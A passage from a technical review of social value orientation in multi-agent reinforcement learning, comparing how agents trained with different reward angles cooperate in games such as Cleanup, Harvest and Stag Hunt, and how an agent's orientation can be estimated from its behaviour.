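McKee and colleagues base their explanation on the symmetry of the situation. Training pushes every agent towards outcomes in which the others earn a lot and it earns little, but if all of them hold back, nobody earns anything. Some agents have to eat the apples, and their identical rewards don't determine which ones. Most of the agents learned restraint, and a minority learned to collect what that restraint produced. An observer would take a collector for a selfish agent, although it had the same 90° target as the others.

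They describe the collectors as going against their own preferences, which slightly overstates it, since the penalty form still rewards a 90° agent for the apples it eats. They also say that such specialists keep their roles however the rest of the group changes between episodes.

This finding comes from only four populations per game. The evidence is mainly how reward was distributed, because the paper's detailed measurements of behaviour all come from mixed populations. Still, two agents that had the same assigned orientation but behaved in opposite ways would be very useful for testing what a hidden state encodes.

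Wei and colleagues found a similar split with only two agents. Their paper went online in July 2026, but it has the layout of a 2022 conference submission, and the methods they compare against date from around that time. They made Cleanup harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time, and trained each kind of agent with ten random seeds. They called an agent a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode and a free rider otherwise.

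| Training reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Total reward per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Altruism combined with fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

With two players, averaging the rewards is the same as giving both agents 45° in the projection form. In all ten runs, one of these agents became the cleaner and the other ate nearly all the apples. The selfish pairs divided the roles the same way, so the split doesn't require concern for others. No apples grow unless somebody cleans, and once one agent has learned to clean, the other has little to gain from cleaning too. The shared reward increased the amount of work by about half. It also changed the inequality, since an agent that gets half of every apple loses nothing by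 letting its partner eat them.

For the combined reward, Wei and colleagues chose a weight of 0.3 on the agent's own reward and 0.7 on the other's, with the fairness exponent at 0.2. They also varied the two settings separately in Cleanup. As the weight on the agent's own reward fell from 0.9 towards 0.1, the pairs cleaned more and divided the work more evenly. When the weight became very small, however, both equality and the sharing of work collapsed, which looks like the altruists' problem again. A stronger preference for equality left the total amount of cleaning about the same but spread the work and the reward more evenly.

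The size of the advantage is uncertain. The weight and the exponent came from a search on the same games. With a reliable cleaning beam, both agents cleaned in only six of ten runs. In Harvest, another apple-gathering game, the combined reward scored 0.72 against 0.58 for the next best, but this comparison used a single random seed. With five agents in Harvest, changing the exponent between 1 and −1 made no clear difference, and even −10 didn't fully stop the decline in returns. The paper includes no comparison with the SVO agents of McKee and colleagues.

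### The same target with unequal rewards

Agents with the same angle can also come to behave differently because their rewards differ. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents in Harvest a 45° target in the penalty form, then made apples worth 0.5 to five of them and 1.5 to the other five. An agent could fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps.

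Suppose all ten agents gather apples at the same rate. For each apple they gather, a low-reward agent gets 0.5 while its co-players average about 1.06, which gives a reward angle of about 65°, 20° above its target. If it removes a high-reward agent for a while, the others' average drops and the angle moves towards 45°. The training reward thus favours attacking better-off agents, even when they have harvested with restraint. An agent at 45° in the projection form would have no such incentive, since its training reward falls whenever a co-player's reward does.

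Both types of agent fired about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were aiming at them, as the formula suggests they would. The gap in time out of the game disappeared when the researchers rescaled each agent's reward to the range it had experienced so far, gave the social term more weight for the high-reward agents, and replaced global information about rewards with local estimates. They ran ten trials of each condition, but they made all three changes at once, so the comparison can't show which of them removed the incentive to attack.

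### Conduct inside a mixed population

The split among identical altruists raises the question of how well the angle predicts conduct when agents do differ. McKee and colleagues examined one mixed population per game, with a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. They recorded 100 episodes in each, drawing five agents at random every time, and related each agent's angle to four kinds of behaviour:

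- **Sparing endangered apples.** In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles more often left the last apple in a patch alone. The score runs from 0 to 1, counts apples eaten early in the episode more heavily, and rose by 0.0065 per degree (p = 0.006).
- **Keeping their distance.** Agents with higher angles stayed slightly further from the others (p = 0.016). Several agents in one patch can exhaust it quickly, so spreading out protects the apples.
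- **Cleaning.** In Cleanup, the amount of pollution an agent removed per episode rose by 1.68 per degree (p = 0.001).
- **Cleaning early.** Agents with higher angles tended to leave for the river while there were still apples in view. The number of visible apples at the moment of leaving rose by 0.028 per degree (p < 0.001), and the result held after the authors controlled for how often each agent went.

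If these slopes are per degree, which seems likely from their size, an agent at 85° would remove about 25 more units of pollution per episode than one at 70°, and its abstention score in HarvestPatch would be about 0.1 higher. These differences are moderate, and they appear in behaviour that no one had explicitly rewarded, such as the choice of when to start cleaning.

But the researchers chose each population at random from those that had earned high returns, and with a mean of 75°, nearly all of its members were between 60° and 90°. The regressions therefore compare strong altruists with somewhat weaker ones, in groups that had already solved their dilemma. A hundred episodes make the estimates for those 30 agents fairly precise, but they can't show whether another population trained in the same way would follow the same pattern. In both games, agents with higher targets experienced higher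 reward angles.

### Where cooperation begins

Guo and colleagues tried more angles in more games. They used the penalty form, tuned its weight at 90° for each game, and then trained uniform groups at five angles. These are their returns for six of the nine games:

| Game | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 11.8 | 60.4 | 160.4 | 162.3 | 162.5 |
| Harvest: Open | 79.7 | 69.0 | 68.3 | 238.4 | 254.5 |
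| Clean Up | 0.02 | 0.06 | 50.6 | 1060.3 | 1410.5 |
| Coop Mining | 210.3 | 208.0 | 416.0 | 630.3 | 647.6 |
| Mushrooms | 5.9 | 51.3 | 291.6 | 321.2 | 400.9 |
| Gift Refinement | 104.3 | 105.1 | 105.2 | 107.4 | 228.0 |

The angle at which groups start to cooperate depends on the game. In Coins, groups at 45° already earn nearly the full return. In Harvest, the return jumps between 45° and 67.5°. In Gift Refinement, where tokens gain value only when agents give them to each other, the jump comes after 67.5°.

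The paper reports that returns rise with the angle and are lowest at 0°. But in its results for the three Harvest games, the groups at 22.5° and 45° earned slightly less than the selfish groups at 0°. These differences may be noise, since the table gives no measure of spread and the SVO settings listed for Clean Up specify one random seed.

Groups that showed more restraint didn't always earn more. In Harvest: Open, the altruistic (90°) groups left about 38 apples on the map and earned about 255, compared with 24 apples and about 420 for groups trained on a common reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that the altruists leave apples uneaten so that others can have them.

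### Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Madhushani and colleagues used the projection form to compare games with different incentives. In three of their games, two agents walk around a map collecting green tokens, which stand for cooperation, and red tokens, which stand for defection. When one agent hits the other with a beam, each agent's share of green tokens becomes its probability of cooperating, so an agent with three green tokens and one red one cooperates with probability 3/4. Both agents receive their expected payoffs, calculated from a table, and start collecting again after a pause.

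The payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt. In this version of Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 4 each, a defector always gets 2, and an agent that cooperates alone gets 0. For each game, the authors trained one group of four agents with orientations of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, and a comparison group of four ordinary selfish agents. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

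The selfish agents in a group all collected much the same mixture of tokens. The SVO agents differed from each other, and those with higher angles collected relatively more green. (The paper says that the ratio of red to green rises with the angle, but it calls this more altruistic, so the ratio is probably the wrong way round.)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each SVO agent settled on cooperating or defecting regardless of its partner. The projection form predicts this, because none of the four angles falls between 14° and 34°, where the better choice depends on the partner. Agents at 20° or 30°, which nobody trained, might well have learned behavior that depended more on the partner.

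Stag Hunt works differently. If an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability $p$, it does better to cooperate when

$$p > \frac{1}{2 + 2\tan\theta}$$

An agent with an orientation of −15° must be 68% confident that its partner will cooperate before cooperating is its own best choice. The required confidence falls to 50% at 0°, 18% at 60° and 11% at 75°. A considerate agent still does best to defect when its partner is sure to defect, but it will cooperate with some uncertain partners when a selfish agent would not.

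In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) proved that making either player more prosocial enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which both learn to hunt together. In their two-player simulations, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. The effect was less reliable with five players. A prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network could lead the others to cooperate, but when everyone played with everyone, or when the lowest individual effort determined the result, even many prosocial agents sometimes didn't help.

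The fourth game, Externality Mushrooms, has five players. Madhushani and colleagues added an agent with a 90° orientation for this game. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to whoever eats it. A green one gives 2, divided among all five players, and a blue one gives 3, divided among the four who didn't eat it. An orange mushroom reduces the eater's reward by 0.1 and can destroy red mushrooms. If everyone eats only red mushrooms, they run out, because each one eaten produces on average only 0.75 new ones.

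If only immediate reward counts, a red mushroom is worth $\cos\theta$ to the eater and a blue one $0.75\sin\theta$, so blue is better above about 53°. The agents at 60°, 75° and 90° ate more of the green and blue mushrooms, while those at −15° and 0° favoured red and sometimes even ate orange. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the chosen angles lie well to either side of the point where behaviour should change. The experiments therefore show that clearly different orientations produce different behaviour, but not what happens at the angles in between.

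### Selfish agents trained against SVO agents

Madhushani and colleagues then froze the SVO agents and trained a new selfish agent to play against them. In Stag Hunt, this agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and mostly defect against defectors. In Chicken, where two defectors get nothing, it learned the reverse. But selfish agents trained only against other selfish agents always defected in Stag Hunt, and in Chicken they mixed cooperation and defection largely regardless of their partner.

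In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the new agent learned to defect against everyone. Its training partners either always cooperated or always defected, so none would punish it for defecting, and a selfish agent earns more by defecting against either kind.

The agents that learned to respond to their partners' behaviour here were selfish. They learned to do so because their partners varied and the game rewarded noticing the differences. This is a reason to be careful about treating attention to others as a sign of concern for them.

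In further tests, these selfish agents played with unfamiliar partners, including some that repeat the other player's last move and some that defect permanently after being betrayed. The table shows scores averaged over the tests, where 0 is the worst agent in each test and 1 is the best. The "earlier versions" columns are for agents that also trained against half-trained copies of their partners.

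| Game | Trained against SVO agents | Trained against selfish agents | SVO agents and earlier versions | Selfish agents and earlier versions | Ordinary selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.668 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.702 | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.846 | 0.660 |

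Agents trained against SVO partners did better than those trained against selfish partners by 0.02 in Stag Hunt, but worse by 0.05 in Chicken. The authors attribute the Chicken result to the test partners, most of which defected often. Agents trained against selfish partners yielded more often to partners that cooperated around 40% of the time, and did better as a result.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all four kinds of specially trained agent defected against every partner, so they should have scored about the same, but their scores range from 0.702 to 0.783. Madhushani and colleagues call this surprising and leave it for future work. With three seeds and an unexplained 0.08 gap between agents that apparently behave alike, the 0.02 advantage in Stag Hunt is too small to count as evidence that training against SVO agents helps with new partners.

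## Estimating an agent's orientation from its behaviour

A designer knows which orientation she assigned to an agent, but everyone else has to estimate one from the agent's behaviour. The designer may also want an estimate, because agents with the same 90° target sometimes end up behaving in opposite ways. Researchers have four main ways to estimate this behavioural orientation.

| Route | Input | Calculation | Output | Main weakness |
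|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward angle | All players' rewards | Arctangent of the others' average over the agent's own | An angle for the outcome | Co-players affect it as much as the agent does |
| Fixed allocations | Choices between set divisions of a reward | Angle of the average choice | An angle for the preference | The agent has to understand the question |
| Fitting | A record of actions, plus assumptions about rewards and mistakes | Search for the angle that makes the actions most probable | An angle with a margin of error | Wrong assumptions give a wrong angle |
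| Human judgement | Impressions of people who played with the agent | Average of their ratings | A warmth score | People mostly see what the agent did to them |

### The outcomes an agent brings about

McKee and colleagues compared target and observed reward angles in the two mixed populations whose behaviour they examined, one per game, with targets averaging 75°. For each extra degree in an agent's target, the observed angle rose by 1.51° in HarvestPatch and 2.08° in Cleanup (p < 0.001 in both). They report that the fitted lines lie below the diagonal, where the two angles would be equal, and conclude that the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets specified.

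The slope describes how quickly the observed angle changes with the target angle, so agents can fall short of their targets even when it is above 1. Whether they do also depends on the line's intercept, which the paper doesn't give. Suppose the line for Cleanup reaches 85° at a 90° target. With a slope of 2.08, it is at 54° for a 75° target and 23° for a 60° target. All these agents fall short, those with the lowest targets by the most. If the lines stay below the diagonal all the way to 90°, a typical agent with a 75° target must miss it by at least 8° in HarvestPatch and 16° in Cleanup.

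Part of this shortfall is arithmetic. In a group of five, an agent with a reward angle of 75° gets about 6% of the total reward. Five such agents would get only 31% between them, which is impossible because their shares must add up to 100%. If no agent's reward is negative, the five angles can average at most 72°, and only when one agent takes everything (one angle of 0° and four of 90°). If all five earn the same, the average is 45°. A population with an average target of 75° therefore can't hit its targets, however well it has learned, so the gap is poor evidence of selfishness.

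The reward angle also changes with the co-players' rewards, even if the agent behaves the same way. An agent that gathers 4 apples has an angle of about 27° if its co-players average 2 apples, and about 63° if they average 8. McKee and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over 100 episodes with randomly drawn groups, which an observer who has watched only one episode can't do.

### Choices among fixed allocations

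The ring and slider measures avoid the problem because nobody else's move affects the result. They are hard to use on an agent trained in a grid world, which can't read a questionnaire. Language models can, and Saponara and colleagues gave eight of them the slider measure, with nine fixed options on each of its six lines. They recorded the probability that a model assigned to each option rather than sampling answers. They then weighted all 531,441 possible sets of six answers by their probability to get a distribution of angles for each model.

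The models' average angles were between 8° and 37°, which lies between the most common human scores. But the angles depended on how the researchers presented the task. They tended to be higher when models predicted a participant's choice than when they made their own, and GPT-5.4 went from self-interested when choosing to prosocial when predicting. Reversing the order of the nine options lowered the angle on average, though it raised GPT-5.4's.

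On average, a model's slider angle also had no detectable relation to how readily it ended the Centipede Game. Saponara and colleagues had each model play two versions of the game. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn, and whoever ends the game takes three quarters of it. If nobody has ended it by the sixth turn, both players get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other.

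The researchers then added an orientation to the prompt by listing a real participant's six slider answers, giving the resulting angle and category, and telling the model to act accordingly. Models given higher angles were generally less likely to end the game. The models' average error in matching how often people ended the game at each turn fell by 25% in the version that can end with nothing and 36% in the version that can end with equal shares.

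So the models can connect a described preference to a suitable strategy. Whether they can work out the preference from six choices is less clear, because the prompt also contained its name. The fit to human behaviour was modest. In the version that can end with nothing, a player choosing at random came closer to the human pattern than six of the eight models, even after the models had received an orientation. One of the two models that beat the random player, GPT-5.4-Mini, had less than a 23% chance of passing a test of the game's rules.

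### Fitting an angle to a few choices

If the options don't come from a ready-made test, an experimenter can fit the angle instead. She needs two assumptions, one about what the agent values and one about how it makes mistakes. Suppose the projection form gives the value $U_k$ of each option $k$, and the agent chooses by a softmax rule:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{U_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{U_j/\tau}}$$

The probability of picking option $k$ rises with its value, and $\tau$ sets the amount of noise. With $\tau = 10$, if one of two options is worth 10 points more than the other, the agent picks it 73% of the time.

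Here are three choices between end points of the slider's lines, written as (own, other):

| Choice | Picked | Rejected | The picked option is better if θ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (85, 85) | (100, 50) | above 23.2° |
| 2 | (100, 50) | (50, 100) | below 45° |
| 3 | (85, 85) | (50, 100) | below 66.8° |

For any candidate angle, the experimenter can calculate the probability of each choice and multiply the three together. With $\tau = 10$, she gets:

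| θ | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.176 |
| 15° | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.340 |
| 30° | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.478 |
| 45° | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.324 |
| 60° | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.077 |
| 90° | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.001 |

The best fit is about 31°. The choices are strong evidence against 90°, but they are only about 1.5 times as probable at 30° as at 45°, so the experimenter would need many more choices to distinguish between those two angles.

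The estimated angle also depends on the assumed noise. With $\tau = 30$, the same three choices fit best at about 15°, because a noisier agent could easily have made the first choice by accident. The agent would then count as an individualist instead of a cooperator. The experimenter can't estimate $\tau$ from these choices either, because the agent has to make some mistakes for the noise to be measurable. These choices are perfectly consistent, so the estimate of $\tau$ goes to zero, and every angle between 23.2° and 45° then fits them equally well.

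The estimate also depends on which formula is assumed. Given a choice between (10, 10) and (10, 20), a 45° agent trained with the penalty form picks the equal split. Someone fitting the projection form to this choice would conclude that the agent is competitive, since only a negative angle gives the co-player's extra 10 a negative value.

### From choices to driving

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same reasoning to whole sequences of actions. An observer assumes that someone is acting to increase an unknown reward and looks for the reward that best explains the actions. *SocialTraj* (2025), a method for predicting drivers' paths, treats the SVO angle as the unknown. It applies the softmax rule to all the paths the driver could have taken, so the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. A Bayesian version assigns a probability to every angle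 and updates these probabilities as the car moves.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, had already estimated drivers' angles in this way. They wanted a self-driving car to predict what other drivers will do, such as whether an oncoming driver will slow down and let it turn. They first learned from recorded traffic what drivers value, such as progress and comfort, and used the projection form to combine a driver's own reward with the other driver's. For each candidate angle, they then calculated how both cars would move if each driver responded as well as possible to the other. The best estimate is the angle whose predicted path is closest to the path actually driven.

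The method was tested on 92 merges on a US highway. The baseline in the table treats the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Model of the drivers | Squared error in predicted position |
|---|---|
| Baseline, no interaction | 1.000 |
| Interacting drivers, all at 0° | 0.947 |
| Interacting drivers, best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Interacting drivers, angle updated during the merge | 0.753 |

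Modelling the interaction alone reduced the error by only 5%, so most of the 25% improvement comes from the angle. But any extra adjustable number tends to improve a fit, and the angle changes quickly. In Schwarting and colleagues' example, a driver is selfish at first and blocks the merge, becomes more prosocial about three seconds later and drops back, and is selfish again once the other car has merged. A person's orientation is unlikely to change twice in a few seconds, so the estimated angle seems to describe what the driver is doing at that moment.

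The same doubt applies to their finding that merging drivers are more competitive than the drivers they merge in front of (p < 0.002). A driver whose lane is about to end has to push in, and may later make room for someone else.

Schwarting and colleagues also simulated a merge in which they knew the other driver's true angle, 80°. Before the cars interacted, the estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain. It moved quickly to the true value as the cars negotiated the merge, then drifted away afterwards. A driver's angle affects their behaviour only when their choices affect another driver, so even a long recording of a car alone on the road contains no information about it.

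*SocialDriveGen* (2025), a method for generating simulated traffic, raises two objections to describing drivers with a single angle. The first is that an angle can't separate a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anybody's safety, including their own. In the geometric model, the reckless driver's arrow is shorter than the selfish driver's but may point the same way. Under the softmax rule, a short arrow has the same effect as a large $\tau$, so recklessness would look like noise. The second objection is that drivers don't know where other people are going, so they can care about another driver's safety and comfort but not about that driver's goals. A formula that includes the other driver's whole reward assumes they can care about all of these.

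### An angle without a fitted preference

Researchers can also calculate an angle directly from how people move. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a simple video game for *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their paths cross. Each can only speed up or slow down, and loses points for doing so. Whoever gets across first receives 50 points, but if they collide, the vehicle loses 100 and the pedestrian 150. The researchers recorded 3,456 encounters between 96 people.

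At every time step, Yang and colleagues gave each player a "reward to self", which grows with the player's current speed and average speed so far, and a "reward to other", which grows with the other player's average speed so far. The SVO angle is the arctangent of reward to other divided by reward to self. Although they call it an orientation, it works like a reward angle, because it describes how the encounter is going. A player who slows down gets a higher angle whether the reason is courtesy or fear of losing 150 points. Both rewards are always positive, so no player can get a competitive angle.

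Yang and colleagues add the two players' angles and treat a sum near 90° as a sign that the players' values are compatible. The sum quickly settled at 90° in smooth encounters and stayed below 90° in collisions, but this follows largely from the formula. The sum is above 90° when the product of the two tangents is above 1. The average speeds cancel in that product (assuming that each road user's speed is scaled the same way in both players' formulas), leaving only the current speeds. The sum is therefore above 90° when the two players together are moving slower than usual, and below 90° when they are moving faster. It is useful as a warning of a collision, but it doesn't measure how much either player cares about the other.

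### What people notice in a minute of play

People form impressions of an agent without calculating anything. McKee, Bai and Fiske tested these impressions in Coins, using selfish (0°) and prosocial (45°) agents. They also made a clumsy version of each by replacing each action with probability 0.5, which gave them four agents. Across three studies, 501 people played with the agents.

In the first study, 101 people each played 12 one-minute episodes, three with each agent, and earned $0.10 per point. After each episode they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was. The first two ratings were combined into a warmth score and the last two into a competence score. Participants rated the prosocial agents as much warmer ($F = 1006.8$) and the steady agents as more competent ($F = 70.6$). The second study, with 99 people, changed the payoffs so that nobody could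 lose points, and the results were similar ($F = 981.9$ and $76.0$).

In the third study, 301 people each played one episode with a single agent, then chose whether to play the next one with it or alone. The difference in warmth was still clear after one minute ($F = 103.4$). For each extra point of warmth, the odds that a person chose the agent were 2.10 times as high, while rated competence made no significant difference. The warmth and competence ratings predicted this choice better than the person's own score did, explaining about 24% of the variation compared with 10%.

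So people can tell a 45° agent from a 0° agent after a minute, but nobody knows how small a difference they can detect. An agent should stop taking its co-player's coins at 26.6°, which lies between those two angles, so the raters were distinguishing agents that take those coins from agents that mostly don't. An agent at 30° should avoid them just as a 45° agent does, and would probably seem just as warm.

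Participants also described the selfish agents as hostile, hateful and "taunting", words that fit a competitor at −45° better than an agent at 0°. Indifference and spite look the same to the person losing the coins. People also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one, although both had the same orientation, perhaps because the clumsy one was worse at taking their coins.

### Why cooperation doesn't reveal its motive

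*Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on robots that move among people, notes that several reward functions can explain any set of demonstrations. For social orientation, this matters most when an agent cooperates because it benefits from doing so.

A completely selfish agent should always cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 if its partner plays tit-for-tat and its discount factor is at least 2/3. A tit-for-tat partner cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and always cooperating gives the agent a discounted payoff of 30. Always defecting gives it 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 14. Alternating between defecting and cooperating gives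 it 26.3.

A 45° agent would also cooperate here, so the two agents would leave identical records. An experimenter who treated each round as a separate game would see each agent cooperating with a cooperator and conclude that both angles are above 34°. She could avoid this mistake by modelling the partner's likely response, as Schwarting and colleagues do for the next few seconds of driving. But then both 0° and 45° would fit the record, and she could not choose between them.

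The opposite mistake is to take an unskilled altruist for a selfish agent. Suppose a 90° agent never learned that cleaning the river makes apples grow. It won't clean, and its co-players will be no better off than if it didn't care about them. The clumsy agents in Coins are a real example. As McKee, Bai and Fiske increased the share of random actions, the prosocial agents became worse at avoiding the other player's coins, although their training hadn't changed.

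Co-players can make an agent look more or less selfish than it is. The few altruistic (90°) agents that collected nearly all the apples in HarvestPatch looked selfish because the rest of their population held back. In Stag Hunt, where a selfish player does best by cooperating with a cooperator, Madhushani and colleagues' selfish agent learned to cooperate with considerate partners.

### Four tests for strategic cooperation

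An experimenter can find out whether an agent cooperates only for what it gets in return by taking the return away.

**One-shot choices.** In a single-round game, the partner can't respond to the agent's choice. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent at 0° should defect, while an agent above 34° should cooperate whatever it expects the partner to do. The slider removes the partner's move altogether. Stag Hunt wouldn't work for this test, because even a selfish agent may cooperate in a single round.

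**Unobserved choices.** A partner can't reward or punish a choice it doesn't see. In HarvestPatch, every agent sees a 15 × 15 window centred on itself, so if an agent sees no others, none of them can see it. An experimenter could use existing recordings to check whether agents still spare the last apple of a patch when they are alone. But sparing the apple can also benefit the agent if it returns to the patch later. A cleaner test would let the agent give up something that only others could then collect.

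The last turn of the Centipede Game is a choice between fixed allocations. In the version that can end in equal shares, the last player can take 180 points and leave 60 for the other player, or pass and split the pot equally. GPT-5.1 passed at every turn, including the last. No moves follow the last turn, so the hope of a return can't explain that pass, but a model's answer to one prompt is weak evidence of a lasting preference.

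If both players know which round is last, the test can affect earlier rounds too. A selfish player who expects the other to defect at the end has no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. In HarvestPatch, a selfish agent has least reason to spare apples near the end. McKee and colleagues' abstention score would miss much of the evidence there, because it gives less weight to apples eaten late and none to those eaten on the final step.

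**New partners.** An agent that expects to meet the same partner again may cooperate to build a reputation. Yang and colleagues guarded against this by putting three people and a computer-controlled player in each session, changing the pairs between trials and never revealing who was playing whom. New partners don't help much in a long episode, because even a stranger can retaliate before it ends. The agents being compared should also all face the same set of partners. Otherwise, differences between the partners will look like differences between the agents.

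These tests are harder to apply to trained agents than to people. A person who hears that this is the last round can change her plan at once. An agent that has only played long games against tit-for-tat may cooperate in a one-shot game out of habit, because nothing in its training distinguished the two. The test is informative only if the agent can detect the difference, for example from a clock in its observations, and has trained on games where the difference mattered. A selfish agent trained on both long and one-shot games, with a signal for each, could have learned to defect in the one-shot games. If an agent with this training still cooperates there, the case that it is concerned for the other player is much stronger.

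None of the four tests identifies the unskilled altruist, because it helps nobody under any of their conditions. To identify it, the experimenter has to check what the agent can do when only it benefits. If an agent cleans the river when it has the orchard to itself but stops when all the apples go to others, lack of skill isn't why it stops. If it doesn't clean in either case, its failure to help isn't evidence of its orientation, and she needs to give it an easier way to help, such as a single step that gives an apple to another agent.

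## What an orientation does and does not require an agent to represent

A considerate agent and a selfish one with good reasons to cooperate can behave alike. Examining their networks might distinguish them, provided the two orientations require different information. Whether they do depends on the reward formula, where the designer puts the social term, and which part of the agent one looks at.

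### What the critic has to predict

Under the projection form, if all players keep to fixed policies, the critic's correct prediction in a situation $s$ splits into two parts:

$$V(s) = \cos\theta\, V_{\text{self}}(s) + \sin\theta\, V_{\text{others}}(s)$$

Here $V_{\text{self}}$ is the agent's own expected discounted reward and $V_{\text{others}}$ is the average of its co-players' expected discounted rewards. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives a short proof for any weighted sum of rewards. At every stage of training, the equation holds for the agents' current policies.

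An agent with a mild concern for others can need a sharper distinction between self and other than an agent that weights both equally. With one co-player, a situation in which a 45° agent can expect 10 and the co-player nothing is worth 7.07 to the agent, and so is the reverse. Its critic therefore needs only the sum of the two expected rewards. In an orchard, it could estimate how many apples the two will eat and ignore who eats them. For a 30° agent, the same two situations are worth 8.66 and 5, so its critic has to tell them apart.

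At any angle, the critic's output is a single number. How much that number reveals about the co-players depends on the game as well as the angle. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, across situations, between the agent's expected reward and the others'. If both vary by the same amount, a perfect critic's prediction accounts for this share of the variation in the others' expected reward:

$$\frac{(\sin\theta + \rho\cos\theta)^2}{1 + 2\rho\sin\theta\cos\theta}$$

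| Orientation | Interests mostly opposed (ρ = −0.8) | Unrelated (ρ = 0) | Mostly aligned (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 0° | 64% | 0% | 64% |
| 45° | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 90° | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When interests are mostly opposed, the selfish critic's prediction contains far more information about the co-players' prospects than the 45° critic's does. The selfish agent does well when the others do badly, so its own prospects are a good guide to theirs. The 45° critic predicts the sum of the two, which barely changes. The competitor's row is the 45° row reversed. So if a probe for co-players' prospects works better on one agent than on another, the difference may be due to the game rather than to how much either agent cares about the others.

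These percentages are lower bounds, because a network can represent much more than its critic's output requires. McKee and colleagues also trained their agents' recurrent layer with contrastive predictive coding, an extra task in which a network learns to recognise which observations will come next. Co-players appear in those observations, so the task should encourage the layer to track their positions at every orientation angle, including 0°.

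### Why the penalty form asks for more

The penalty form subtracts a penalty from the agent's own reward, and that penalty can't be separated into a part for the agent and a part for the others. For example, ignoring smoothing, a 45° agent might face two possible futures. In one, both players get 5 for certain. In the other, a coin toss decides which player gets 10 and which gets nothing. Each player's expected reward is 5 in both futures, so the projection form values both at 7.07. Under the penalty form, the certain future has no penalty and is worth 5, while the coin toss always ends 45° off target and is worth $5 - 0.785w$, with angles in radians. A critic given only the two expected rewards could not produce both penalty-form values, because its inputs would be the same for both futures.

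This is a standard problem in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a utility function combines an agent's several rewards. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) explains that the best policy can depend on whether the function is applied to each step's reward, each episode's total or the long-run average, unless the function is linear.

The smoothing that McKee and colleagues apply also makes the reward angle depend on past rewards, through running totals that fade over time. If the agent and its co-players each have a total of 1, one more apple for the agent moves the angle from 45° to about 27°. If the totals are both 10, the same apple moves it only to about 42°. The critic can therefore use the totals themselves, not just their ratio. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes the usual remedy for nonlinear utilities, which is to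 add the rewards received so far to the agent's input. Hughes and colleagues did something like this for their inequity-averse agents. McKee and colleagues' agents see only part of the map, so their critics may have had to estimate the totals from what the agents could see.

Under the projection form, the rewards that co-players have already collected matter only as a clue to what they will collect next. Each further apple for a co-player adds the same amount to the agent's reward whether that co-player has eaten fifty or none, so even a 90° agent has no other reason to remember which co-players have collected little. A probe for the co-players' reward over the last fifty steps is therefore a fair test of concern in an agent trained with the penalty form, but a poor one in an agent trained with the projection form. A better target for the projection form is the co-players' expected future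 reward.

### Critics without a social term, and selfish agents with one

If the designer adds the social term to the advantage instead of the reward, the critic still predicts the agent's own reward. An agent that Mohamed and colleagues trained this way could clean a river for the benefit of others without its critic estimating their rewards. The model that estimates the co-players' rewards shares features with the policy, but only the training program has to run it on other agents' observations. When the agent acts, the policy uses only the agent's own observations.

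An agent can also have a value function for others' reward while giving that reward no weight. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, trained simulated vehicles with two value functions, one for the vehicle's own reward and one for the average reward of the vehicles within a certain radius. The program computes an advantage from each and weights the two advantages by the cosine and sine, respectively, of an angle between −90° and 90°. Because the angle is used only in this weighting, a vehicle at 0° would still have a trained value function for its neighbours' reward, but the corresponding advantage would be multiplied by zero.

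In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues drew a random angle between 0° and 90° for each vehicle in each episode and gave it to the policy as an extra observation. A probe for the orientation would succeed on such a policy simply because the angle is in the input. In most SVO agents, the network never receives the angle, which appears only in the program that computes the reward.

### What the policy needs

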